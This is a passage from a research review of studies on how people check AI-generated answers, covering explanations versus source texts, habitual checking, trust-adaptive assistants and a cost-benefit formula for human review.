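People given the AI explanation were fastest, but they missed about 60% of the errors. Their overall accuracy was not significantly lower than the other groups', because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those. All three groups were similarly able to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′). They differed mainly in response bias (c), as the explanations made people much more willing to accept answers. People given the explanation were also as confident in their judgments as those who had read the article.

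The paragraphs seem the best compromise for simple checks. They saved about 13 seconds per answer compared with the full article, and people didn't miss more errors. But people rejected more right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes lacked the necessary evidence. For answers that combined several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to a species, people were most accurate with the full text. The difference was statistically significant compared with the explanation group but not the paragraph group.

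The experiment put AI explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers instructed the model to justify each answer, while participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was right. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong anyway, but it usually argued for the answer it was given. A model asked to look for errors might have helped people find more of them. The times also cover only correct judgments, so they leave out the time people spent on errors they missed.

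Yazan and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Si and colleagues. People checked claims faster with ChatGPT's explanations than with passages from Wikipedia, and about as accurately overall, but they did worse when ChatGPT was wrong.

### People who always check and people who never do

Irons and colleagues left out articles for which participants had hardly opened the checking aid, so their results describe how well people check once they decide to. Yazan and colleagues studied whether people decide to check. They asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong half the time. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button to search the web, or use any other site. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

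Eighty-two people visited at least one website other than an AI tool for every one of the six questions, and 63 never visited one. Only 54 visited such sites for some questions but not others, although 115 later said they checked only when they had a reason to. Some of the 115 may have used other AI tools to check selectively, but most people seem to have checked, or not checked, out of habit.

People were less likely to visit other websites if they trusted chatbots more, and somewhat more likely if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot was actually wrong made no detectable difference. People therefore did not focus their checks on the answers that most needed them, which a reviewer with little time would have to do.

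This does not fit well with Vasconcelos and colleagues' account if people weigh effort and benefit afresh each time. But they may instead settle on a general policy and stick to it. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest that people form a rule about when to follow an AI and rarely examine explanations individually. The six questions were also much alike, so someone who found one worth checking had good reason to check them all.

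Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict more correct answers. But Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which sources conflict, so this result does not show that checking is useless. One question was which South American country has the greatest variety of plants after Brazil. The researchers counted Colombia as correct, but Venezuela ranked higher on a Wikipedia page, so a person could check conscientiously and still get the wrong answer.

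People who tended to consult other AI tools got more answers right. But they were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so the tools may not explain their higher accuracy. People who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly less accurate when it was right. This result is more encouraging for AI literacy than most findings on courses, but the researchers did not teach anyone about chatbots, and people who already know about them may differ in other ways.

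The sample may not be typical, because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed had a search button in front of them and knew the researchers were recording their browsing, so people may check less in ordinary use.

### Stepping in only when trust is extreme

If some people check too much and others too little, the same intervention will not suit them all. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested an assistant that changes its behaviour according to how much the user trusts it. Some participants were graduates answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing fictional patients. Each made 30 decisions. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

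When doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they switched to a wrong diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust in the AI was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. In these cases, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The assistant then intervened only at these extremes. When trust was 4 or lower, it gave reasons for its answer, and when trust was above 8, it gave reasons the answer might be wrong. Both interventions reduced the mistakes they targeted and made final decisions more accurate at those moments. Giving the supporting reasons every time worked less well, and doctors who always saw them became less accurate.

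Most of these experiments used a simulated AI. In a smaller test with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, 30 people used the adaptive version and 30 used the ordinary one. The figures cover cases where the person and the model initially disagreed.

| | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right answers when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong answers when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
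| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Across moments of trust and distrust, the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. People seem to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just accepting more of everything when given supporting reasons and rejecting more of everything when given opposing ones. However, each group had only 30 people.

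Making people wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer also reduced over-reliance when their trust was high. When trust was low, showing an "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds before the answer did not reduce mistakes. Waiting may also explain part of the benefit of the supporting reasons, because people who saw them had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer.

Pausing only when trust is high takes less time than pausing at every decision, but the assistant has to detect when trust is high. In these experiments, people rated their trust after every decision, just after learning whether the AI was right. Reviewers at work seldom find out so quickly. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of decisions and outcomes, their best method's estimates correlated with people's own ratings at only about 0.5, and no method could reliably identify moments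 of very high or low trust.

### When checking is worth its cost

The value of extra checking depends on how many errors it catches, how many good outputs it causes people to reject and how long it takes. A simple formula combines them:

net gain per decision = p·ΔD·L − (1 − p)·ΔF·K − T

- p is the share of outputs that are bad.
- ΔD is the increase in the share of bad outputs that the reviewer catches.
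- L is the loss from missing one.
- ΔF is the increase in the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects.
- K is the cost of each wrongful rejection.
- T is the cost of the extra time.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of outputs are bad and each missed one costs $1,000. Extra checking catches an additional 20% of the bad outputs (ΔD = 0.2), but it also rejects an additional 10% of the good ones (ΔF = 0.1), at $50 each, and takes $2 of the reviewer's time per decision. On average, it saves $10 in missed errors and loses $4.75 in rejected good outputs, so after the reviewer's time the net gain is $10 − $4.75 − $2 = $3.25 per decision. If a missed error costs only $500, the saving falls to $5 and the extra checking loses $1.75 per decision. It breaks even when a missed error costs $675.

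In this example, wrongful rejections cost more than twice as much as the reviewer's time. If a reviewer caught the same errors without rejecting any more good outputs, the company would gain $8 per decision at the higher stakes and $3 at the lower. Reviewers who are better at telling good outputs from bad can therefore make checking worthwhile in cases where reviewers who are only more suspicious would not.

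Choosing what to check can help even more. Suppose a warning light flags 10% of the outputs, including half of all the bad ones. A quarter of the flagged outputs are then bad, and checking each flagged output gains $44.25 on average when a missed error costs $1,000. Averaged over all outputs, the gain is about $4.43 each, compared with $3.25 for checking everything, and the reviewing takes a tenth of the time. At the lower stakes, where checking everything loses money, checking only the flagged outputs still gains about $1.93 per output, averaged over all outputs. These gains depend on the light being this accurate, and Yazan and colleagues' study shows that people's own sense of when to check may not be that accurate.

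The detection rates implied by Irons and colleagues' results can go into the same formula. Compared with the AI explanation, the full article raised the share of errors caught by about 33 percentage points and the share of right answers rejected by about 7, and it took 20 seconds longer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of answers are wrong, a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour and each wrongful rejection costs $1. Reading the article is then worthwhile when a missed error costs more than about $25. The threshold could be higher in practice, because 30% of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and reviewers who rarely see errors may catch a smaller share of them.

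A training course may cost little per decision. A 20-hour course for a reviewer paid $60 an hour costs $1,200 in wages, or 12 cents per decision over 10,000 decisions. It is less certain whether trained people take longer over each decision. Puppart and Aru timed this and found no difference, but their students' only training was reading a short text.

There is little evidence on whether longer training slows people down. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial all had the same training and the same time limit, so the trial can't show whether the course slowed them down. The main results from Clerc and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Koyuturk and colleagues cover what people decided and how good their answers were, but don't compare decision times. Bahner and colleagues counted how many readings students checked, which is only a rough measure of effort.

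Extra time also doesn't guarantee better judgment, as Puppart and Aru's slower students and Levy and colleagues' readers showed. A study of training would therefore need to record decision times as well as both kinds of mistake, so that a company could tell whether its reviewers had become more skilled or only slower.
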